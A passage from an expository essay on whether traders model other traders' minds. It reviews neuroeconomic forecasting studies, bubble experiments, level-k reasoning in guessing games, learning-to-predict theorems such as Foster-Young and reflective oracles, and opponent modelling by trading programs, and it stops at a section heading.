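People could do well in the market task without thinking about insiders. In both the market task and the moving-shapes task, they watch shapes move around a screen and predict the next few seconds, so a general talent for following movement would produce a correlation between the two. That talent wouldn't explain the correlation between the market task and the eye test, which uses still photographs, but this correlation is less certain than the one with the moving-shapes task.

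Bruguier and colleagues also found a statistical pattern that could help. Price changes showed a persistence like that in GARCH models, in which large changes tend to follow large changes and small ones tend to follow small ones. The simplest GARCH model predicts the variance of the next change from the last change and the last variance:

next variance = a + b × (last change)² + c × (last variance)

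Suppose a is 0.1, b is 0.3 and c is 0.6, with prices in cents. In ordinary trading the variance is 1, so a typical change is about 1 cent. If the price then jumps by 3 cents, the next variance is 0.1 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, and a typical change is about 1.8 cents. This helps a forecaster decide when to answer "the same", but doesn't tell her whether the price will rise or fall. It may also help her notice that insiders are trading, and a program could do both from the price record.

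The brain scans have a similar problem. Bossaerts and colleagues warn against "reverse inference", which means concluding that people are thinking about minds because a brain area involved in such thinking is active. That area, which they call the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, also helps people track hidden quantities unrelated to minds, much as a navigator estimates a ship's position from noisy radar readings.

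The price contained information about the hidden dividend only in the sessions with insiders. A viewer who was just trying to estimate the dividend would therefore have had more to do in those sessions, even if she never thought about what the insiders wanted.

There is some evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex responds to minds in particular. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes experiments in which this region was more active when people believed they were playing a game against a person rather than a computer, including in one experiment where the opponent's play was identical either way. *Mentalizing in an economic games context is associated with enhanced activation* found that questions about beliefs engaged the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex both in ordinary stories and in economic games.

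A similar design would work for markets. Researchers could show all participants the same replay, telling half that insiders were trading and the other half that a program was nudging the price towards the dividend. Both groups would have to estimate the same hidden dividend, but only the group told about insiders would have a reason to think about anyone's intentions.

### Influencing an opponent

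The evidence that people model one another is better in games with a single opponent. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns money if she works and he inspects, or if she shirks and he doesn't. The employer earns money in the other two cases, so each player can exploit the other if the other's choices are predictable.

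The employee could repeat whatever has earned her the most so far, or she could predict the employer's next choice by extrapolating from his past choices. A cleverer employee would also consider how her own choices affect his. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of an inspection, and then he inspects while she is working. If she only extrapolates, she might raise her estimate to 55%. But he has just seen her working and may inspect less, so she might raise it only to 51%. She could even work for several rounds to make him less likely to inspect, and then shirk.

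Hampton and colleagues compared models of these three strategies in 2008. According to *The social brain*, the model that included the player's influence on the opponent best explained what people did. Bossaerts and colleagues report that activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much players expected their choices to influence the opponent. Activity in the temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back and side of the brain, tracked the error when the opponent didn't act as expected. Both signals were stronger in people who tried harder to influence their opponents.

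In 2017, Hill and colleagues tested whether the temporoparietal junction contributes to this behaviour by temporarily disrupting it with magnetic pulses while people played the same game. The players stopped trying to influence their opponents. This is stronger evidence than a scan because the researchers changed the brain activity instead of only observing it. However, the right temporoparietal junction also seems to be necessary for doing well in tasks about probabilities that involve no opponent, as Rotaru, Kalev and colleagues (2021) note in *Transferring cognitive talent across domains to reduce the disposition effect in investment*.

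The case is weaker for the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* reports that a group of 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex could still reason in this way about an opponent in the inspection game. If people can reason this way without the area, its activity in the market study is a less reliable sign of what the viewers were thinking.

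An employee could also learn to influence her employer without attributing any beliefs to him, just by noticing that he inspects less often after she works. But, like someone who extrapolates from the engineer's past orders, she would have to start learning again if the payoffs changed. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* reports that most people adjust their strategies as their opponents become more or less sophisticated.

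The viewers in the scanner had no such influence, because the trades they watched were already over. The engineer in the bridge market is a closer match, because she has to consider what the market makers will conclude from each order she sends.

### Riding a bubble

Theory of mind may cost people money when there are no insiders to detect. In a standard laboratory experiment on bubbles, an asset pays a random dividend 15 times and then becomes worthless. If the average dividend is 24 cents, the asset is worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents less after each payment. Traders could calculate this value, but prices often stay far above it before they crash.

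For *In the Mind of the Market* (2013), De Martino, O'Doherty and colleagues replayed markets like these, some with a bubble and some without, to people in a scanner. They told the viewers that nobody had inside information. Whenever the replay paused, viewers could buy or sell at the best recorded prices.

During bubbles, activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex rose with the value of a viewer's holdings, but only in viewers who were riding the bubble. The signal was stronger in people who scored well on the eye test. De Martino and colleagues concluded that theory of mind makes people more likely to ride bubbles and lose money.

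They suspected that uneven order flow was to blame. If orders arrive independently at a constant average rate, the gaps between them vary only as much as chance would predict. De Martino and colleagues measured departures from this pattern and found that, in the bubble markets, these departures correlated with activity in the same part of the brain, especially in the people most inclined to ride the bubble. Medical Xpress (2013) quotes Bossaerts, one of the researchers, calling this a "group illusion". He said that when participants notice inconsistent order flow, they conclude that "there are people who know better in the marketplace", although nobody does.

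A statistical forecaster could make the same mistake. Economists use a measure called PIN to estimate from trading records the probability that an order comes from an informed trader. Bossaerts and colleagues describe their measure of uneven order arrivals as related to PIN, and point out that theirs gave a signal even in markets with no informed traders. Anyone who had learned to treat uneven arrivals as a sign of insiders would have been wrong in those markets, whether she thought about the insiders' intentions or only looked at the measure.

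Buying during a bubble can also make sense. Suppose ten dividends remain, so the asset is worth $2.40, but it trades at $3. A trader who buys now and sells after the next dividend makes an average of 34 cents if the price rises to $3.10. If the price falls to its true value of $2.16, she loses an average of 60 cents. She expects to profit as long as she thinks the chance of a crash is below about 36%. Like Harrison and Kreps's investors, she pays more than the asset is worth to keep because she expects to resell it.

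Someone who reads other traders well might therefore join a bubble deliberately and leave in time. Bossaerts and colleagues suggest that theory of mind predicts who joins, while something closer to gut feeling determines who gets out. They cite a 2014 study by Smith and colleagues in which activity in the insula rose before people made well-timed exits. They also suggest that moderate ability to read others may make people vulnerable to bubbles, while greater ability may protect them. Rotaru and colleagues, including Bossaerts, summarise the research more favourably, writing that investors with better social skills sell at better times during bubbles.

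### From good forecasts to profits

A good price forecast isn't enough to make money, because a trader also has to decide how much to buy and when to sell. Published accounts differ on whether theory of mind helps with those decisions.

*What Makes a Good Trader?* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter, 2018) identifies theory of mind as one of three drivers of trading performance, along with fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and cognitive reflection (the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind). Bossaerts and colleagues, however, cite the experiment as evidence that theory of mind improves forecasts but not trading performance, which contradicts the published paper. They add that biases such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely, predict trading success better.

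The review's summary seems to be out of date. It was already in a draft by Bossaerts, Suzuki and O'Doherty (2016), which cited a working paper from 2015. Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter (2016) named theory of mind and cognitive reflection as the two main drivers of performance in a revised working paper. The published version is probably the better guide to their findings.

The two accounts may also be closer than they look. Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter describe theory of mind and cognitive reflection as complementary, because traders benefit from knowing how informative an order is only if they can use that knowledge. A market maker may realise that an order came from the engineer and still not know how far to move the price. Suppose theory of mind is worth $4 to traders with high cognitive reflection and nothing to everyone else. If half the traders are in each group, the average benefit is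 only $2, which could easily fail to show up in a simple correlation between theory of mind and earnings.

Rotaru and colleagues studied a different obstacle to making money, the disposition effect, or the tendency to sell winning investments too soon and keep losing ones too long. Their 68 participants traded a stock whose price moved at random between good and bad spells, so there were no intentions to infer. People who scored well on theory-of-mind tests were at first no less prone to the effect than the other participants.

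The participants then practised choosing investments for another person, who never had past gains or losses to consider. The disposition effect fell by 85% among those who scored above the median on one of the tests, which involved inferring what people in social situations were thinking, but it didn't fall among the other half. The result needs repeating because the drop only just passed a one-sided significance test. If it is confirmed, it would mean that theory of mind can help people ignore their own past losses, which is useful to a trader but doesn't involve predicting what others will do.

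### A larger test of forecasters

Corgnet, Deck and colleagues returned to forecasting with 125 people. They asked participants what an asset was truly worth, rather than where its price would go next as in the 2010 experiment, so participants didn't need to predict price movements unrelated to value.

Each participant watched 60 recorded markets, for 30 seconds each. Twelve traders had bought and sold an asset worth 50, 240 or 490. In some of the markets, two or six of them knew the true value. In others, all twelve had a clue that ruled out one of the wrong values, so together they had enough information to work it out. Participants gave a probability for each of the three values, and received a payment in dollars of

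½ × (1 + 2p − S)

where p is the probability they gave to the true value and S is the sum of the squares of all three probabilities. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that people earn the most on average by reporting the probabilities they really believe. Someone who believes the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10% expects to earn 73 cents by reporting them honestly, but only 60 cents by putting everything on her favourite.

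Corgnet and colleagues divided the markets by whether prices had stayed fairly close to the true value. They also varied the display. Every participant saw a finished price chart, and some also saw a moving replay, the order book, or both. Adding up the reported coefficients gives the change in average forecast error for a participant whose moving-shapes score was one standard deviation higher (p-values are in brackets).

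| | Price chart only | Chart with a replay or the order book | Chart with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices close to the true value | −3.6 (0.13) | −4.5 (0.02) | −5.6 (0.04) |
| Prices far from the true value | −3.5 (0.17) | −1.3 (0.63) | +6.5 (0.06) |

People who did well on the moving-shapes task made smaller errors when prices were informative and they could see at least some of the trading. When prices were misleading and they could see everything, they seem to have made larger errors. This pattern fits both earlier experiments, since the 2010 markets usually had insiders and the bubble markets had none.

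The effects are small, though. The difference was 5 or 6 for an asset worth between 50 and 490, while forecasts were worse by about 138 on average when prices were far from the true value. The evidence is also fragile. Corgnet and colleagues had four main predictions, two of them about theory of mind. After they corrected for testing all four, the results for those two were significant only at the 6% level, not the usual 5%.

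The result for the eye test didn't replicate. Its scores didn't consistently predict forecasting errors and were almost uncorrelated with the moving-shapes scores (−0.02). If both tests measured a single ability to read minds, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other. Corgnet and colleagues think the moving shapes test how well people infer intentions from behaviour, while the eye test measures how well they recognise emotions. An order book doesn't show facial expressions, so it makes sense that recognising emotions would be less useful for forecasting.

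Participants also did a task closer to the market maker's problem. After every five markets from the same group of traders, they had to say how the information had been distributed among those traders. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the moving-shapes test assigned about two percentage points more probability to the correct answer. They were no better at judging how many of the traders had scored well on a test of cognitive reflection.

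The prediction that did survive the correction was that manipulative people would make smaller errors when prices were far from the true value. These were people who admitted in a questionnaire to things like pretending to like someone to get favours. Corgnet and colleagues had expected this result because people who try to mislead others may suspect other traders of doing the same, and so trust prices less. If that is the reason, the manipulative participants were also reading intentions, but they were considering what a trader wanted others to believe. A trader who sees a spoofer's order for 2,000 contracts has to consider this too. But the experiment didn't measure what these participants suspected, so they may simply have paid less attention to prices.

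Corgnet and colleagues conclude that forecasting skill is real, contrary to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's suggestion that success in markets is often an illusion of skill. Personal characteristics predicted who forecast well, which shouldn't have happened if success were only luck. However, participants were no better at the end than at the beginning, even though they learned the true value after every forecast.

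### Is the market an agent?

Bossaerts and colleagues argue that people take the intentional stance towards the market itself, as if it were one agent, much as a newspaper might describe "Mr Market" as feeling neglected. This is a bolder claim than saying that people think about insiders.

They don't think the market is an agent. Prices come from many people trading with one another, and a group's choices often don't fit the preferences of any single person. Suppose three members of an investment club vote on which contract to buy. One ranks them bridge, election, weather; another ranks them election, weather, bridge; and the third ranks them weather, bridge, election. A majority prefers bridge to election, election to weather, and weather to bridge. A forecaster could predict each vote from the members' preferences, but she couldn't work out which contract the club "wants" most.

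The experiments give little support to the claim that people see the market as a single agent. In the 2010 study, some of the traders were insiders, and the viewers knew it. In the bubble study, Bossaerts's explanation was that viewers imagined people who knew better. Somebody who thinks "a few of these traders know something" is attributing knowledge to individuals she can't identify, which is different from thinking "the market wants to go up". In the 2021 study, moving-shapes scores predicted how well people judged who knew what, which also suggests that people were thinking about individual traders.

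Bossaerts and colleagues also rely on a 2016 study by Suzuki and colleagues of what they call financial contagion. Participants watched somebody else accept or refuse gambles and tried to predict the choices. This changed their own willingness to take risks, though good predictors were no more affected than bad ones. The experiment doesn't show how people think about a market, because participants watched only one decision-maker, which they took to be either a person or a program built to choose like a person.

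Treating the market as a person could also lead traders to predict reversals too soon. People who try to choose at random tend to switch too often, and Bossaerts and colleagues suggest that traders who see the market as human may expect it to do the same. That expectation would be badly wrong for order flow, because the orders in Tokyo came in long runs as large investors split up their purchases and sales.

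Dennett would point out that the stance can still be worth taking if it predicts well. Suppose half the traders in the bridge market think the bridge has a 30% chance of opening on time, the other half think it has a 70% chance, and the price is the average of their beliefs, $0.50. A report then comes out that is four times as likely if the bridge is on schedule as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the pessimists move to 63% and the optimists to 90%, so the price rises to $0.77. A forecaster who imagines a single trader with a belief of 50% predicts $0.80, only three cents too high.

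If the two groups instead start at 10% and 90%, the price is still $0.50 before the report, and the forecaster still predicts $0.80. But the pessimists move only to 31% and the optimists to 97%, so the price rises to $0.64. The error from treating the traders as one person grows as they disagree more, and the forecaster can't tell from the price alone how much they disagree.

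## Can traders who all model one another predict one another?

The people who watched recorded markets were forecasting trades that had already happened, so their expectations could not change the price. In a live market, the other traders are forecasting too, and what they do depends on what they expect everyone else to do. Entrants in Keynes's newspaper contest have the same problem when they guess which faces the others will pick. Keynes believed some people carried this reasoning to the fourth or fifth degree and beyond.

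### Two-thirds of the average

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) measured how many steps people take in reasoning about one another, using numbers instead of the faces in Keynes's contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Nagel points out that if the target were the average itself, as in Keynes's contest, an experimenter couldn't tell how many steps each player had taken.

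A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50, so she should pick 33.3. If she thinks the others will all work this out, she should pick 22.2, and if she thinks they will work that out too, 14.8. Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, such as picking at random, and a level-k player makes the best response to level k−1:

guess at level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

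After ten steps the guess is 0.9, and further steps bring it ever closer to 0. Everyone picking 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only her own. If anyone picks a higher number, whoever picks the highest could improve her chances by lowering it.

Nagel ran this game with 67 people in four sessions, for a prize of about $13. Their first guesses averaged 36.7, so the target was 24.5.

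| Steps of reasoning | Guess | Distance from the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Without end | 0 | 24.5 |

A player who assumed that everyone was fully rational would have picked 0 and done almost as badly as one who picked 50. Nobody picked 0, and nearly half of the guesses were close to what one or two steps of reasoning would give. At most a tenth reflected three or more steps. Another tenth were above 67, although the target can't be higher than 66.7.

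The best guess can fall between levels. Suppose a player expects 30% of the others to pick 50, 40% to pick 33.3 and 30% to pick 22.2. The average is then 35, so she should pick two-thirds of that, or 23.3.

Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. Across the four sessions, the average guess fell from 36.7 in the first round to 23.9, 15.9 and then 9.2. Nagel found no sign that players were learning to reason more deeply. When she counted steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common choice in every later round. A simpler rule explained most of the changes. Players whose guess had been too large a fraction of the previous average usually chose a smaller fraction the next time, and those whose fraction had been too small usually chose a larger one.

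Someone who saw only the first two averages could have extrapolated well here. The second average was 65% of the first, and applying that ratio again gives 15.6 for the third round, close to the actual 15.9. But the same method would have failed if the rules had changed. When Nagel set the target at four-thirds of the average, the guesses rose, and by the fourth round 68% of players picked 100. A forecaster who knew that people wanted the prize and usually reasoned a step or two ahead could have predicted the change of direction before anyone played.

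### Selling before everyone else

Nagel compares the falling guesses to markets where traders profit by acting slightly earlier than their competitors. Suppose the price of the bridge contract starts at $0.50 and rises by a cent a day. Every trader thinks the price is too high and knows that an official report on day 30 will bring it down, but they all hold on, hoping to resell at a better price.

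A trader who expects the others to wait for the report should sell on day 29. If they all plan to sell on day 29, the price will collapse then, so she should sell on day 28. The same argument leads back to day 1, when she would get $0.50. But if most of the others stop after the first step and plan to sell on day 29, she could wait until day 28 and get $0.77, which is 27 cents a contract more than she would get by assuming they reason as far as she does.

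Coricelli and Nagel (2009), in *Neural correlates of depth of strategic reasoning in medial prefrontal cortex*, scanned people's brains while they played the guessing game. Low-level players chose as if the others would pick at random, while high-level players expected the others to reason as well. High-level reasoning correlated with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, as did a measure of "strategic IQ", which is related to winning. These are only correlations, and people with damage to that area could still reason about an opponent in the inspection game.

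### When deeper models pay

Simulations can compare traders who differ only in how deeply they model one another. In *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, Vidal and Durfee (1998) had programs buy and sell information. Some learned only which of their own actions paid, while others modelled their rivals, or their rivals' models. The deeper models helped more when prices fluctuated more, and Vidal and Durfee could use the fluctuations to predict the benefit. A seller gains little from knowing how her rivals think when prices are steady.

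Hu and Wellman (2001), in *Learning about other agents in a dynamic multiagent system*, simulated a market where traders post offers to buy and sell. Traders who learned about the others did better on average than those who didn't. But among the learners, those who assumed the least about how deeply the others reasoned generally did best. The more elaborate assumptions were often wrong, like those of someone who picks 0 in the guessing game.

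De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested simulated players in four competitive games. Players who thought about what an opponent wants and believes had a clear advantage over opponents who didn't. Thinking about what the opponent believes about them gave a further clear advantage, but another level of this reasoning added little.

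Rock-paper-scissors shows why modeling an opponent more deeply eventually stops helping. Suppose an opponent's record suggests that she will play rock. A player who only extrapolates from that record plays paper. If he expects her to foresee this and play scissors, he plays rock. If he expects her to foresee that as well and play paper, he plays scissors. One more step brings him back to paper, the choice he would have made by extrapolating alone.

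The value of prediction also depends on how many others are predicting. *Collective motion of predictive swarms* simulates creatures competing for a resource, so it is only an analogy for markets. A few creatures that predicted the future did better than a crowd that just moved towards more of the resource, and looking further ahead helped them. When most of the others were predicting too, those that predicted more got less.

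### Morning or afternoon?

In the guessing game, everyone can agree on 0, but other games have no number or action that everyone can settle on. Suppose the engineer sends one order a day, either in the morning or in the afternoon, and the market maker can quote cautiously in only one of the two sessions. He wins if he picks the session in which she trades; otherwise she wins. Each learns afterwards what the other did. This game is called matching pennies, after the version in which two people each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ.

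If each win is worth $1 and both of them know it, the only equilibrium is for both to choose by tossing a coin. Each can then predict the other perfectly in the sense of correctly giving each choice a probability of 50%, but neither can predict what the other will actually do.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, showed what goes wrong when the players don't know exactly what the outcomes are worth to each other. Suppose the engineer makes $1.10 if she trades in the morning while the market maker is off guard, $1 if she does so in the afternoon, and nothing if he is on guard. If she thinks he will guard the morning with probability q, her expected profits are

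morning: 1.10 × (1 − q)

afternoon: 1 × q

These are equal only if q is 1.10/2.10, which is 11/21, or about 52.4%. If her forecast is 52%, she makes more by trading in the morning, so if she is perfectly rational, she will always do that. If it is 53%, she will always trade in the afternoon. She has a reason to toss a coin only if her forecast is exactly 11/21.

She will almost certainly never make that forecast. After ten days, there are 4^10 possible records of what the two of them did, about a million. Whatever method she uses, it can produce at most one forecast for each record. But the value of an unguarded morning could have been any number in a range, for example $1.10 or $1.1037, and the chance that it exactly balances one of those forecasts is zero.

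So she will choose one session for certain. If the market maker forecasts well, he will guard that session, but if she also forecasts well, she will foresee this and trade in the other one. At least one of them must therefore be forecasting badly. The economist James Jordan made this argument in 1993 about players who care only about today's result, and Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead.

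In their theorem, a player learns to predict if the average squared difference between her forecasts (p) and the probabilities her opponent is actually using (q) goes to zero:

(1/T) × Σ (p_t − q_t)² → 0 as the number of rounds, T, grows

This allows occasional bad forecasts, as long as they become rare. The theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players randomize among all their actions in every equilibrium. Before play starts, small random amounts change the payoffs, and each player sees only her own payoffs. If both players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's actions, then with probability 1 at least one of them never learns to predict the other, and their play doesn't come close to an equilibrium.

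Planning ahead makes the proof harder, because patient players might follow complicated patterns without any randomness. Foster and Young rule this out by supposing that both players forecast well for a long stretch. The players' combined gains are close to zero, and either can guarantee roughly zero by tossing coins, so neither can expect to make much more. But if the engineer were nearly certain to trade in one session, the market maker would foresee it and make a profit. Both must therefore choose at random throughout the stretch, and a perfectly rational player does this only if her payoffs balance exactly, which has probability zero.

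### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds whatever the players believe at the start and however they learn, so it applies both to a market maker who extrapolates from the engineer's past sessions and to one who works out what she wants. Either could avoid its conclusion if he and the engineer each knew exactly what every outcome was worth to the other and both expected the equilibrium. But he can't get that information from her orders alone.

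Real traders may escape it more easily, by being slightly careless. If the engineer's forecast is 52%, her expected profit is 52.8 cents in the morning and 52 cents in the afternoon, so she would give up less than half a cent by tossing a coin to choose between them. Two traders who don't care about half a cent could both toss coins, and both would be right to forecast 50%.

The difficulty is also mainly for the players themselves. Suppose the engineer and the market maker each treat how often the other has chosen the morning so far as the probability for today, and choose the best response. This method is called fictitious play. Foster and Young note that in games like matching pennies, the players' long-run averages approach the equilibrium. An outsider could therefore forecast fairly well how often the engineer will trade in the morning over the next year. The market maker, who needs to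 know about today, would keep assigning some probability to each session even though the engineer was choosing one for certain.

People in such games often try to do better than playing at random. According to *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction*, they tend to look for exploitable habits in their opponent's play. They may do so even when it can't help them. In the experiment in *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal*, people who played rock-paper-scissors treated their opponent as having intentions, although the researchers had programmed the outcomes in advance.

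### A grain of truth

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved a more hopeful result. They considered players who start with a probability for each strategy the others might be using, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and choose the best response to what they expect. The players learn to predict one another and end up close to a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain what Kalai and Lehrer called a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using.

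A trader can learn to predict another even if he initially gives her actual strategy a very small probability. Suppose the engineer always alternates between trading in the morning and in the afternoon. The market maker starts out thinking there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, and otherwise expects her to choose by tossing a coin each day. Each further day of alternation is twice as likely if she is alternating on purpose, so it doubles the odds that she is. After ten days the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1. If he had started with a probability of zero, it would have stayed at zero however long she alternated.

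The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the engineer chooses her strategy based on what she expects him to do. Each player's list of strategies the other might use has to include the one the other will find best, which depends on the other's own list.

Some lists of strategies do include their own best responses. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. It fits two market makers who both profit while neither cuts the spread. Suppose every strategy on the list is to keep the spread wide until some date and then cut it, or to cut it for good as soon as the other market maker does. A market maker who thinks her rival will probably cut on day 20 should cut on day 19, and that strategy is also on the list.

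In the engineer's game, by contrast, suppose each player believes that the other tosses a weighted coin every day, and tries to learn the weight. If the market maker estimates that the engineer trades in the morning 60% of the time, and a win is worth the same to him in either session, his best response is to guard the morning for certain. He isn't tossing a coin, and by the same reasoning neither is she, so each player's strategy is missing from those the other considers possible.

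John Nachbar argued from 1997 onwards that this problem is general. As Wyeth and colleagues state his result, no set of strategies for games like this can meet four conditions at once. Players using strategies from the set must learn to predict each other. The set must survive simple changes, such as swapping "morning" and "afternoon". It must always contain a nearly best response for each player. And if it contains a strategy that involves chance, it must also contain one without chance that always takes an action the chance-based strategy had a reasonable probability of taking.

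### An oracle for both traders

Two trading programs could try to predict each other by simulation. The market maker's program runs a copy of the engineer's program to predict what it will do. But the engineer's program starts by running a copy of the market maker's, which runs another copy of the engineer's, and so on, so neither program finishes.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposes a way to avoid this, using an imagined device, or oracle, that answers questions about programs without running them. A program can use the oracle to check whether another program will choose the morning with a probability above some number, such as 50%. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above that number and no if it is below, and can answer at random if the probability is equal to it.

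This last rule prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to choose the morning, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always choose the afternoon, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would be wrong too. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program chooses the morning with a probability of exactly 50%, so the rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

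*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the oracle to build a suitable list of strategies. The list contains every strategy that a program can follow with access to random numbers and the oracle. A player can give some probability to every strategy on the list, and her own best response is also on it, because a program with the oracle can compute that response. Each player's beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth about the others.

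Nachbar's result doesn't apply to the list because the list breaks his condition about chance. Some of its strategies use the oracle's random answers so thoroughly that no deterministic strategy can imitate them forever. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because payoffs are limited to real numbers that a program can handle. The oracle can also settle unclear cases in a way that makes the engineer's two options worth exactly the same, so she can choose at random and still be perfectly rational.

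Leike and colleagues focused on players who don't know the rules of the game. Such players may do badly if they always choose what looks best, so they use Thompson sampling instead. Each player picks a possible explanation of her surroundings at random, in proportion to how probable she thinks it is, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. In time, each player is very likely to be using a strategy close to the best response to the others.

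Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They solve that case. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the present end up choosing each side about half the time.

But no ordinary program can answer every question as the oracle does. A program can produce a series of estimates that get as close to the right answers as anyone likes, but it can't determine when they are close enough. Suppose its estimate of the chance that the engineer trades in the morning goes from 40% to 48% to 51%. The market maker has to set his prices today, and he doesn't know whether the next estimate will be 52% or 20%. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical, though they hope the approximations will lead to practical methods.

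The players also have to consult the same oracle, because there can be several consistent ways to settle the unclear cases, and a shared oracle fixes one for everybody. Real traders have no such oracle. If each built a private approximation, they might settle those cases differently and mispredict each other again.

Even with the oracle, an outsider may be unable to forecast the result. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do best together by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Players who use Thompson sampling may not end up cooperating, because always cheating is also an equilibrium. What they do depends on their initial beliefs and on chance. Similarly, two market makers who had learned to predict each other could settle on either a wide or a narrow spread.

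### A bar with room for sixty

A crowd can sometimes reach an equilibrium without anyone modelling anyone else. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide each Thursday whether to go to the El Farol bar in Santa Fe. They enjoy it if no more than 60 people come and would rather stay at home otherwise.

No forecast can be right if everyone shares it. If everyone expects 40 people, they all go and the bar is packed, and if everyone expects 80, nobody goes. In Arthur's simulation, each person has several rules for predicting attendance from past weeks, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person uses whichever of their rules has recently been most accurate and goes if it predicts 60 or fewer. None of the rules involves what the others want or believe.

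Average attendance in the simulation settles around 60. Arthur explains that if 70% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 for a long time, only about 30 people would come. Rules that predicted about 30 would then look accurate, and people would switch to them. Individuals never settle on one rule, but the mixture of rules stays roughly balanced.

Zambrano (2004) showed mathematically that this process makes attendance resemble the game's Nash equilibria, in which everyone goes or stays at home at random. If each of the 100 people went with a probability of 60%, attendance would have a standard deviation of about 5. Someone who always forecast 60 would then be close nearly every week without knowing anything about the people. But she still couldn't say whether next Thursday would be slightly too busy, which anyone deciding whether to go needs to know.

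The same thing could happen if 100 market makers decided each day whether to quote prices for the bridge contract, and there was only enough business for 60 of them. The number quoting could settle near 60 even if they all used simple rules of thumb.

This depends on people having different rules. If everyone used "the same as last week", attendance would jump between 0 and 100. The people also have a goal, even though nobody attributes one to anyone else. They want to avoid a crowd, which is where the limit of 60 comes from. If the bar became larger, past attendance would mislead a forecaster who didn't know this, just as the engineer's old orders did after the television series.

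### How many steps to take

A trader who knows what the others want still doesn't know how many steps ahead to think. Everyone in Nagel's game wanted the same prize, yet their guesses were spread over most of the scale. A trader deciding when to leave a bubble has to estimate how early the others will sell, and the best evidence may be how early they sold in previous bubbles. She has to extrapolate from their past behavior to make good use of the goals she attributes to them.

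A trader's estimate of the others can go out of date quickly, because they are learning from the same record. In Nagel's game, the best guess in the first round was 24.5, but by the second the target had fallen to about 16. But the guesses kept falling, so a player could learn to stay slightly ahead of them.

The market maker lacks even that advantage. If he works out that the engineer prefers to trade in the morning, he can profit until she notices that he is always on guard then. He can profit again by expecting her to switch to the afternoon, until she expects that too. Each step may be worth taking, but none gives him a forecast he can keep using.

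## Do artificial traders model their rivals, and does it help them?

When the market maker guards the morning, he never finds out what the engineer would have done if the afternoon had been guarded instead. Researchers who study trading programs can test such alternatives by running the same market again with a single order changed. They can also decide what a program records about its rivals and read those records.

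### Bidding against nine others

A program can learn to trade without modelling its rivals, by trying various actions and repeating those that have been profitable. The rivals' habits affect which actions are profitable, so they influence what the program learns, but the program keeps no record of what they do. The alternative, opponent modelling, is to build an explicit model of another player's strategy, type or goals from its observed actions.

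In *On the Importance of Opponent Modeling in Auction Markets*, Mahfouz, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested a bidding program that modeled its rivals against one that did not, in a series of 50 auctions. Ten bidders each submitted a secret bid, the highest bidder won and paid its bid, and everyone then saw all the bids. Eight bid at random, each around its own average. The other two could adapt, and the prize was worth more to them than to the others. One adjusted its bids according to how much its earlier bids had earned. The other also estimated the distribution of each rival's bids and looked for the best response. The program that modeled its rivals won 58.2% of the auctions, the one that did not won 34.5%, and the eight random bidders together won 7.3%.

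Modeling rivals helps partly because a trader learns more from each round. A bidder who offers 50 cents and loses to a bid of 60 learns from her own result only that 50 cents wasn't enough. If she also tracks her rivals' bids, she can tell that 61 cents would have won. So part of the advantage may come from using more data.

Mahfouz and colleagues counted wins, but a bidder can win more often and still make less profit. Suppose the prize is worth $1 to a bidder, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from zero to 80 cents. A bid of 80 cents always wins and makes 20 cents, while a bid of 50 cents wins 62.5% of the time but makes 31 cents on average.

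The winning program also did not attribute goals to other traders. It learned the distribution of each rival's past bids separately and extrapolated, assuming that future bids would follow the same distribution.

### Sorting traders into types

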